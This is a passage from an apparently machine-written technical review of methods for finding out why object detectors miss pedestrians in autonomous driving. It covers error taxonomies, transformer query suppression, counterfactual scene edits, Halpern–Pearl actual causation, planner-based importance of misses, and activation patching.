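*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) also classifies the missed pedestrians rather than the faults that caused the misses. It separates pedestrians hidden by other people or by objects from those in clear view, then divides the visible ones by their height in the image. The cut-off of about 190 pixels corresponds to a distance of 22 metres, which they calculate a car needs for emergency braking from 30 km/h. This helps engineers decide which misses are most dangerous. They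 use "background" error to mean a missed pedestrian who is farther away, not one whom the classifier took for background.

*WorkIng* adapts TIDE's error types to 3D detection on highways, using distances between box centres instead of IoU. It also flags scenes where one detector does well and another badly, and treats these as signs of a weakness in the worse detector's architecture. But one of its three detectors uses only cameras and another only lidar, so the difference in performance could equally come from the sensor.

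### What changes with transformers

Transformer detectors such as DETR have no separate proposal step or non-maximum suppression, so the five mechanisms don't apply to them directly. Miller and colleagues left transformers to future work. No later study seems to have extended the mechanisms to transformers or applied the original algorithm to driving data.

A simple part of the extension would be to check whether any object query's box overlaps the missed pedestrian and, if so, how the network scored it. Researchers would also have to allow for a new kind of failure, in which the detector runs out of queries. Carion and colleagues tested this with images containing many copies of the same object. DETR, which has 100 queries, detected nearly every copy when there were up to 50, but missed more and more as the number approached 100.

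Suppression is harder to identify because it happens inside the network, through self-attention between the queries. *DS-Det* (2025) explains that training gradually raises the score of the query matched to an object and lowers the scores of similar queries. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024) describes the ideal case, in which one query specializes in the object and all the others output "no object".

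Suppose query A has a well-placed box with an IoU of 0.68 but a person score of 0.04, while query B has an IoU of 0.45 and a score of 0.60. The algorithm of Miller and colleagues would attribute the miss to the classifier mistaking the pedestrian for background. But A's score may instead be low because the network treated A as a duplicate of B, which would produce the same final scores.

*MDS-DETR* (2026) describes a detector that makes this step easier to inspect. A separate attention layer compares the queries, and duplicate queries attend to similar ones that have higher confidence. In the case above, strong attention from A to B would suggest suppression. According to the paper, self-attention maps in earlier DETR models were often too hard to interpret for this purpose.

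Researchers can also cut the connection between two queries and run the detector again. Zhang and Zhang did this with DETR and DINO, a later transformer detector, in *Local Gains and Fixed-Assignment Set Losses in Shared Set Decoders* (2026). For one object in each of 710 images, they blocked the second-best query's attention to the best query in one layer. As a control, they cut the best query's connection to an unrelated query.

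Quality here is the class score multiplied by the IoU. Compared with the control, the second-best query's quality rose by 0.096 in DETR and 0.037 in DINO, but the average quality over all the objects in the image fell by 0.006 in DETR and 0.009 in DINO. When the researchers matched the boxes to the objects again, the average loss remained clear only for DINO. Even then, the second-best query improved while quality over the whole image fell in 285 of the 710 images for DETR and 433 for DINO.

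If cutting a connection restores a missed pedestrian's score, the connection was lowering the score in that image. The connection may still be useful for suppressing duplicate detections of other objects. Zhang and Zhang also caution that they selected particular pairs of queries and that a fall in their quality measure doesn't necessarily mean lower average precision.

Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, tested whole components by setting random weights to zero. In DETR, removing half of the targeted weights in the encoder's self-attention lowered the F1 score for classification by 29 percentage points. Doing the same to the self-attention between object queries had almost no effect. The queries may still need it, because the F1 score excluded boxes that matched no object and so would not have revealed any duplicates the damage produced. The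 results are also averages over a dataset, so they don't identify the component behind any particular miss.

### Is "the classifier failed" an explanation?

Knowing that the classifier rejected a well-placed box helps narrow down the cause of a miss, but the fault may lie in the features the classifier received. Miller and colleagues never attribute a miss to the backbone, because the backbone doesn't locate or classify objects. If the backbone produces almost the same features for a pedestrian's dark coat as for the road, even a good classifier may reject the box around her, and their algorithm will still attribute the miss to the classifier.

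Across three backbones, Faster R-CNN misclassified as background between 58.2% and 59.0% of the objects it missed on COCO. The study concludes that the failure mechanisms depend mostly on the detector's architecture or training. But the three backbones have related designs and could lose similar information. Applying a probe to the features of the missed pedestrians would be a more direct test.

The category "taken for background" is also broader than its name suggests. The algorithm checks only whether any object class reaches 0.3, not the background score. Suppose a classifier gives a pedestrian's box 0.28 for person, 0.27 for bicycle, 0.25 for car and 0.20 for background. The algorithm would put this miss in the category, although background has the lowest score of the four. The category may therefore include some misses caused by uncertainty between classes.

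The diagnosis also depends on the confidence threshold. The flickering pedestrian from the first section would alternate between a success and a classifier failure as her confidence score moved slightly above and below the threshold.

Correcting the classifier's score would not always restore the detection. If a badly placed box scores 0.60, raising the well-placed box's score from 0.22 to 0.45 only changes the diagnosis from "taken for background" to "suppressed by a worse box". The algorithm reports only one fault per miss, so another may remain hidden until engineers fix the first.

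Applied to the Tempe crash, an algorithm of this kind might have shown only that Uber's classifier assigned the pedestrian to the wrong class, which investigators already knew from the log.

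## Changing the scene or the network to find causes

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian at night. She is wearing a dark coat, and a parked car's headlight is shining beside her. Anyone who blames the coat is making a claim about something that didn't happen, namely that the detector would have found her in a different coat. Under the but-for test, the coat is a cause if that claim is true.

Investigators could apply the test by recreating the scene and running the detector on four versions of it. The table shows invented scores for two detectors, both with a confidence threshold of 0.3.

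| | Both factors needed | Either factor enough |
|---|---|---|
| Dark coat, headlight on (what happened) | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Light coat, headlight on | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Dark coat, headlight off | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Light coat, headlight off | 0.62 | 0.58 |

The first detector finds her if the investigators change either the coat or the headlight, so both are but-for causes of its miss. The second detector still misses her after either change alone, so neither is a but-for cause of that miss. But it finds her easily when both are gone, so investigators who tried only one change at a time would wrongly rule out both.

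The confidence threshold determines which case applies. Neither change alone would let the first detector find her at a threshold of 0.5, while either would let the second find her at 0.2. Even for the second detector, each change raises the score. Investigators should therefore record the scores as well as whether the detector found her.

### Actual causes

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of "actual cause" that handles such cases. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) explains Halpern's later version, which has three conditions. The cause and the outcome must both have occurred. Changing the cause must prevent the outcome, possibly with some other facts held at their actual values. The cause must also contain nothing unnecessary.

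For the first detector, the coat and the headlight each meet these conditions alone. For the second, they meet them only together, so the pair is the actual cause. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) calls each member of such a pair "part of a cause".

Holding other facts fixed matters when a second fault would have caused the same miss. Suppose the dark coat makes the proposal step of a two-stage detector drop the only box around the pedestrian. If the coat had been light, the box would have reached the classifier, which would have rejected it because of the headlight's glare. By the but-for test, the coat is not a cause, since the detector would have missed her anyway. But the classifier never rejected a box around her in the actual frame, and if we hold that fact fixed and lighten the coat, the detector finds her. The coat is therefore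 an actual cause of the miss, and the headlight is not. To test this, engineers would have to lighten the coat in the scene and also change the network so that the classifier can't reject the box.

Philosophers still disagree about how to define a cause. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, argues that checking definitions against people's intuitions about problem cases isn't enough to settle the matter. He returns to the idea that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. For the second detector, the dark coat and the night together are enough for a miss without the headlight, but the night alone is not, so the coat counts as a cause in its own right. Whichever definition investigators use, they have to test the two factors both separately and together.

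### One change at a time in a simulator

In a simulator, researchers can change one property of a scene and render it again with everything else the same. An early example, *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging* (2019), used simulated scenes to debug a detector, including some where the sun was rising ahead of the car and others where one car hid another.

In *Causal Scene BERT*, Resnick, Litany and colleagues (2022) looked for scene changes that consistently make a detector fail. In each of 10,000 scenes from the simulator CARLA, they changed either the weather or the type, direction or position of one vehicle. A language model trained on descriptions of ordinary scenes chose the new value, to keep the scenes realistic. The researchers scored the detector on each scene by multiplying every box's confidence by its IoU and averaging the results. The table shows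 how often a change lowered this score by at least 0.2, or the reverse change raised it by as much.

| Changed to | Large effect | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Diamondback bicycle | 24.4% | 123 |
| Cloudy and dark | 19.4% | 36 |
| Vehicle facing the camera | 15.0% | 20 |
| Cybertruck | 6.4% | 94 |
| Citroën C3 | 1.6% | 188 |

Resnick and colleagues then applied the same changes to new sets of scenes. Bicycles and turned vehicles were still hard to detect, but to the researchers' surprise, the detector did well in cloudy, dark weather. The original figure for darkness came from only seven of the 36 scenes. The researchers conclude that weather is not a conclusive factor.

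A single change can also have several effects. When a bicycle replaced a car and the score fell, the detector may have been bad at finding bicycles, or the car may have been hiding another vehicle that the detector now had to find. The score covers the whole scene, so it can't separate these explanations. Scoring the changed object separately would help.

The researchers blame the poor results for bicycles on bicycles being rare in the training data. When they added bicycle scenes, average precision for bicycles rose from below 30 to above 50. Adding scenes that were hard for any reason raised it only to 43. This supports their explanation, although extra training could also compensate for a weakness with a different cause.

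Simulators can record much more about each pedestrian than a camera can. *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (2023) uses 7,394 CARLA images with each pedestrian's distance, visible fraction, size in pixels and 3D model. Such records let researchers compare pedestrians who differ in only one of these respects. The paper tests a network that labels pixels rather than drawing boxes.

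None of these studies varied a pedestrian's clothing at night. An experiment could test every combination of two coats, a headlight on or off, five distances and three degrees of occlusion, using 60 images per street. Unlike changing one factor at a time, this would show whether the coat matters only when the headlight is on.

Researchers first need to choose which factors to vary. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) uses a statistical model of driving data to pick out scenes with unexpected misses, which experts then review. The experts identified possible new triggering conditions in 33 of 62 scenes. Their suggestions included cars loaded on a trailer and errors in the dataset's labels. These remain candidate causes until someone changes them and runs the detector again.

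### Editing real photographs

Generative models can change a photograph without a simulator. To make a counterfactual image, a program encodes the photograph as a list of numbers z₀ and searches for a nearby list z whose image G(z) produces a different output. In simplified form, it minimizes:

loss(G(z)) + λ ‖z − z₀‖²

The loss is low when the model gives the desired output, and λ controls how heavily large changes are penalized. *STEEX* (2022) keeps the layout of a driving scene and changes the appearance of chosen regions, while *OCTET* (2023) can also move objects. Both mainly explain models that make driving decisions, such as whether the car can move forward. For a missed pedestrian, the search could find the smallest change that raises her score above the threshold. If that change lightened her coat, the coat would be a good candidate for the cause, but the search might instead find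 some other change that raises the score.

Researchers can also choose the edit themselves. In *Semantically Grounded Explainability for Pedestrian Detection Using Anatomical Proportions and Grid-Based Visualization*, Galdi and Giot covered a different part of every pedestrian's body with a block of the region's average colour. They used drone footage of university campuses and a detector trained on CrowdHuman.

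| Hidden part | Average precision | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.51% | 57.38% | 90.28% |
| Head (top eighth) | 81.98% | 55.09% | 87.45% |
| Legs (bottom quarter) | 79.83% | 54.53% | 86.26% |
| Lower half | 68.37% | 49.74% | 80.52% |
| Upper half | 35.25% | 30.22% | 59.96% |

The detector's average attribution map was brightest on the legs, but hiding the upper half hurt detection by far the most. One likely reason is that the detector can use other evidence when the legs are hidden. When Galdi and Giot hid the lower parts of the body, the highlighting moved to the upper body. Petsiuk and colleagues, using other detectors and random masks, also found that the upper body mattered most.

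Some of the apparent misses may be pedestrians the detector recognized but drew badly placed boxes around. A tight box around the visible half of a person would have an IoU of at most 0.5 with the full box, which might be too low to count as a match. Judging by the recall and precision figures, hiding the upper half more than tripled the number of boxes that matched no pedestrian, and the increase equals about half of the lost detections.

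*Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling* (Son, Almutairi and Kusari, 2025) changed the surroundings instead. Objects were cut out of Cityscapes street scenes and pasted onto unrelated photographs, and the mAP@50 of a standard detector fell from 65.4% to 43.1%. This suggests that the detector relied on the street around an object, but pasting also leaves unnatural edges, which may have lowered the score too. Pasting the same objects onto other streets would help separate the two effects.

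Son and colleagues also built a version that processes objects and background separately in an early layer. It scored 73.6% on the original images and 59.8% on the pasted ones. However, even during testing it needs a correct outline of every object, which a car would not have. When they enlarged the outlines by about 10%, its score on the original images fell to 65.6%, almost the same as the standard detector's.

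### Which misses would change the car's path?

Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, removed objects one at a time from 210 front-camera frames in nuScenes and filled the gaps with generated background. They gave each image to Alpamayo 1, a model that plans the car's path directly from camera images. To measure an object's influence, they calculated the average distance between the paths planned with and without it over T time steps:

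AD = (1/T) Σₜ ‖pₜ(removed) − pₜ(original)‖

Removing a bus shifted the path by 0.66 metres on average, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35. Red lights had more influence than green ones (0.76 metres against 0.23). But the results for individual objects were unstable. Across three random seeds, only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank within their scene. Comparing paths for the same unaltered image across seeds would show how much of each shift was noise.

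These results concern planning rather than detection. If removing a pedestrian doesn't change the path, Alpamayo 1 may have missed her, or it may have detected her but didn't need to change the path. She may also be one of several reasons to stop. Panda and colleagues give the example of a person on a crosswalk in front of two red lights, where removing any one of the three might change little. A separate detector, YOLOv8, chose the objects to remove, so the study leaves out any that YOLOv8 missed.

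Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, avoid that problem by adding objects instead. They insert a hypothetical object into the list of detections that the planner receives and check whether its action changes. If S is the list and π(S) is the planner's action, the places where an unseen object would matter are:

Z(S) = { x : π(S with an object at x) ≠ π(S) }

Their main planner bases its action on how sharply the car would have to brake to stop in time. It slows down if this reaches 1.0 m/s², brakes hard if it reaches 3.5 m/s², and otherwise keeps its speed. A car travelling at speed v must brake at v²/2d to stop within a distance d. At 10 m/s, detecting a previously unseen stationary object in the car's path would change the action at any distance up to 50 metres if the car is keeping its speed, but only within about 14 metres if it is already slowing down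 for something else.

This method shows which misses would matter, but only to that planner and for the assumed size and speed of the object. The planner only checks a corridor extending 1.2 metres to each side of the car's centre line. Missing a pedestrian standing 3 metres to the side wouldn't change the planner's action, even if she were about to cross, so the method would wrongly treat the miss as unimportant.

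Pham Cong and colleagues use the result to decide where to run the detector again at a higher resolution. Across three datasets, the second run recovered 41%, 51% and 75% of the objects that required braking and that the first run had missed. For pedestrians and cyclists, it recovered 24% to 45%. The second run also tests what caused a miss. It uses the same detector on the same frame, so if it finds a pedestrian that the first run missed, low resolution was a but-for cause of the miss.

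### Replacing activations

A change to the scene can restore a detection without revealing which step inside the network made the difference. Activation patching tests the steps directly. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes the procedure for driving and robot models that follow instructions, and it could work on a detector as follows:

1. Run the detector on a frame in which it finds the pedestrian and on one in which it misses her, and save the activations from both.
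2. Run it on the failed frame again, but at one layer and position, replace the activations with those from the successful frame.
3. Let the rest of the network finish its calculation and record her score.

If M is the score, the effect of the replaced activations a is:

effect = M(failed frame, a from successful frame) − M(failed frame)

The flickering pedestrian from the first section scored 0.34 in one frame and 0.28 in the next. If replacing the second frame's activations around her legs with those from the first frame raised the score to 0.33, those activations would account for 0.05 of the 0.06 difference. Replacing a whole layer would be uninformative because, unless something bypasses that layer, every later calculation would be the same as in the first frame and the detection would always return.

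The test is slow because it has to be repeated for every layer and position. The two frames also have to line up. If the pedestrian has moved by one cell of the feature map, the replacement may put part of her in the wrong place. Rendering one simulated scene twice, with the headlight on and off, would avoid this misalignment.

A test that restores a missed detection still needs controls. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026), a study of a language model, also runs the test in reverse, by putting activations from a failed run into a successful one. It also inserts activations from other runs to check whether any change would have the same effect. Engineers could similarly insert the activations for a different pedestrian whom the detector had found. If these restored the detection equally well, the test would show only that strong pedestrian features produce a detection.

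Patching can also give partial answers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applies it to a vision transformer that counts objects. In one test, the model counted only one object in an altered version of an image with three. Copying a rectangle's activations from the original image into the middle layers of the run on the altered image raised the count to two, but never to three. Similarly, a detector could miss a pedestrian because several features are damaged, and repairing any one of them would not be enough to recover the detection.

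According to *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025), most patching studies use language models. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) patches a vision model on a task close to detection. It swaps the attention maps behind two generated points to test whether the model then outputs the points in the opposite order. No published study seems to have replaced a detector's activations from a failed frame with those from a successful one.

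Such a study could provide the kind of causal account described in the first section. Engineers would render the pedestrian with the headlight on and off to confirm that switching it off restores the detection. They would then keep the headlight on and replace only the features that the classifier receives for her box with those from the headlight-off render. If that also restored the detection, the headlight would have caused the miss by changing those features. If it didn't, they could test the proposal step next.

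### Switching off directions and connections

Engineers who have found a concept vector for glare can remove glare from the activations and see whether a missed pedestrian's score rises. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) does this for image classifiers by subtracting the part of the activations a that lies along the concept direction w. If w has length 1, the result is:

a′ = a − (a · w) w

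Suppose a is (0.5, 2.0) and w is (0.6, 0.8). The dot product is 1.9, so a′ is (−0.64, 0.48). This removes the glare component but makes the first activation negative. If the layer ends in a ReLU, it never produces negative values, so the rest of the network would receive an input unlike any in training. A change in the score might come from that rather than from the missing glare. Subtracting a vector of the same length in a random direction would be a useful control.

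A successful test would support a stronger claim than a probe alone. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a probe's direction can become evidence about the mechanism once researchers use it to intervene.

Researchers have changed detectors internally, though mostly to learn how they work in general. Dreyer and colleagues switched off channels in YOLOv6, which made it miss some surfboards. Son and colleagues multiplied background activations by factors from 0.5 to 2.75 to measure how much detectors depended on the background. Hütten and colleagues found that damaging the cross-attention in a single decoder layer of DETR made the boxes worse but improved classification by up to 1.3 points. The same component can therefore help a detector locate objects and hinder it in classifying them.

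The way researchers make a change can also affect the result. Zhang and Zhang cut connections between object queries in DETR and DINO, which improved the box they were studying. Cutting a connection also makes the query spread its attention over the others. They tried a gentler edit that swapped the weights of two connections, keeping their sum the same. Cutting improved the box by 0.081 more than swapping did in DETR and 0.035 more in DINO, which is most of the improvement from cutting in each model. The two edits differed in strength, so the comparison isn't exact, but much of the improvement may have come from the disruption that cutting causes rather than from the lost connection.

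### Objections and replies

Editing an image can add unintended details. *Bridging Day and Night* (2026) reports that programs that turn daytime images into night scenes often add false lights, which lead to false detections. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) found unnatural textures in some generated night images. If a detector missed a pedestrian in such an image, the darkness might not be the reason. Researchers can check for this by having the same program regenerate the scene without changing the light, or edit a patch of empty road. If the detector's score falls as much as it did with the night image, the editing is probably to blame. This control is easy to run, but it can't rule out artefacts that appear only when the program darkens the scene.

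Simulated scenes have no such editing marks, but their materials, lens flare and sensor noise may differ from those in real camera images. A detector that is sensitive to a dark coat in simulation may therefore not be sensitive to one on the road. Real tests are slow, so it makes sense to use the simulator to choose a few that check the most important results. Feldman and colleagues switched real emergency lights on and off, and a similar test could compare two coats on a pedestrian dummy on a closed road.

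When several causes could each produce a miss, changing one factor at a time will overlook them, as with the second detector at the start of this section. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical because ten factors have 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations of any size. Resnick and colleagues tried two successive changes, but limited the first to nine types to keep the search manageable. They were looking for pairs that made a detector fail, whereas investigators of a miss need pairs that restore a detection. Investigators can start by changing all the suspected factors at once. If the detector then finds the pedestrian, they can undo the changes one by one until it misses her again.

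The cause of a miss in one frame may not cause misses elsewhere. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) points out that Halpern's definition doesn't require a cause to be sufficient. A crash investigator may not need a sufficient cause, because the question is what happened in that frame, but an engineer who wants to prevent the next miss needs one. She would have to repeat the same change in many scenes and report the fraction of all scenes tested in which it restored the detection.
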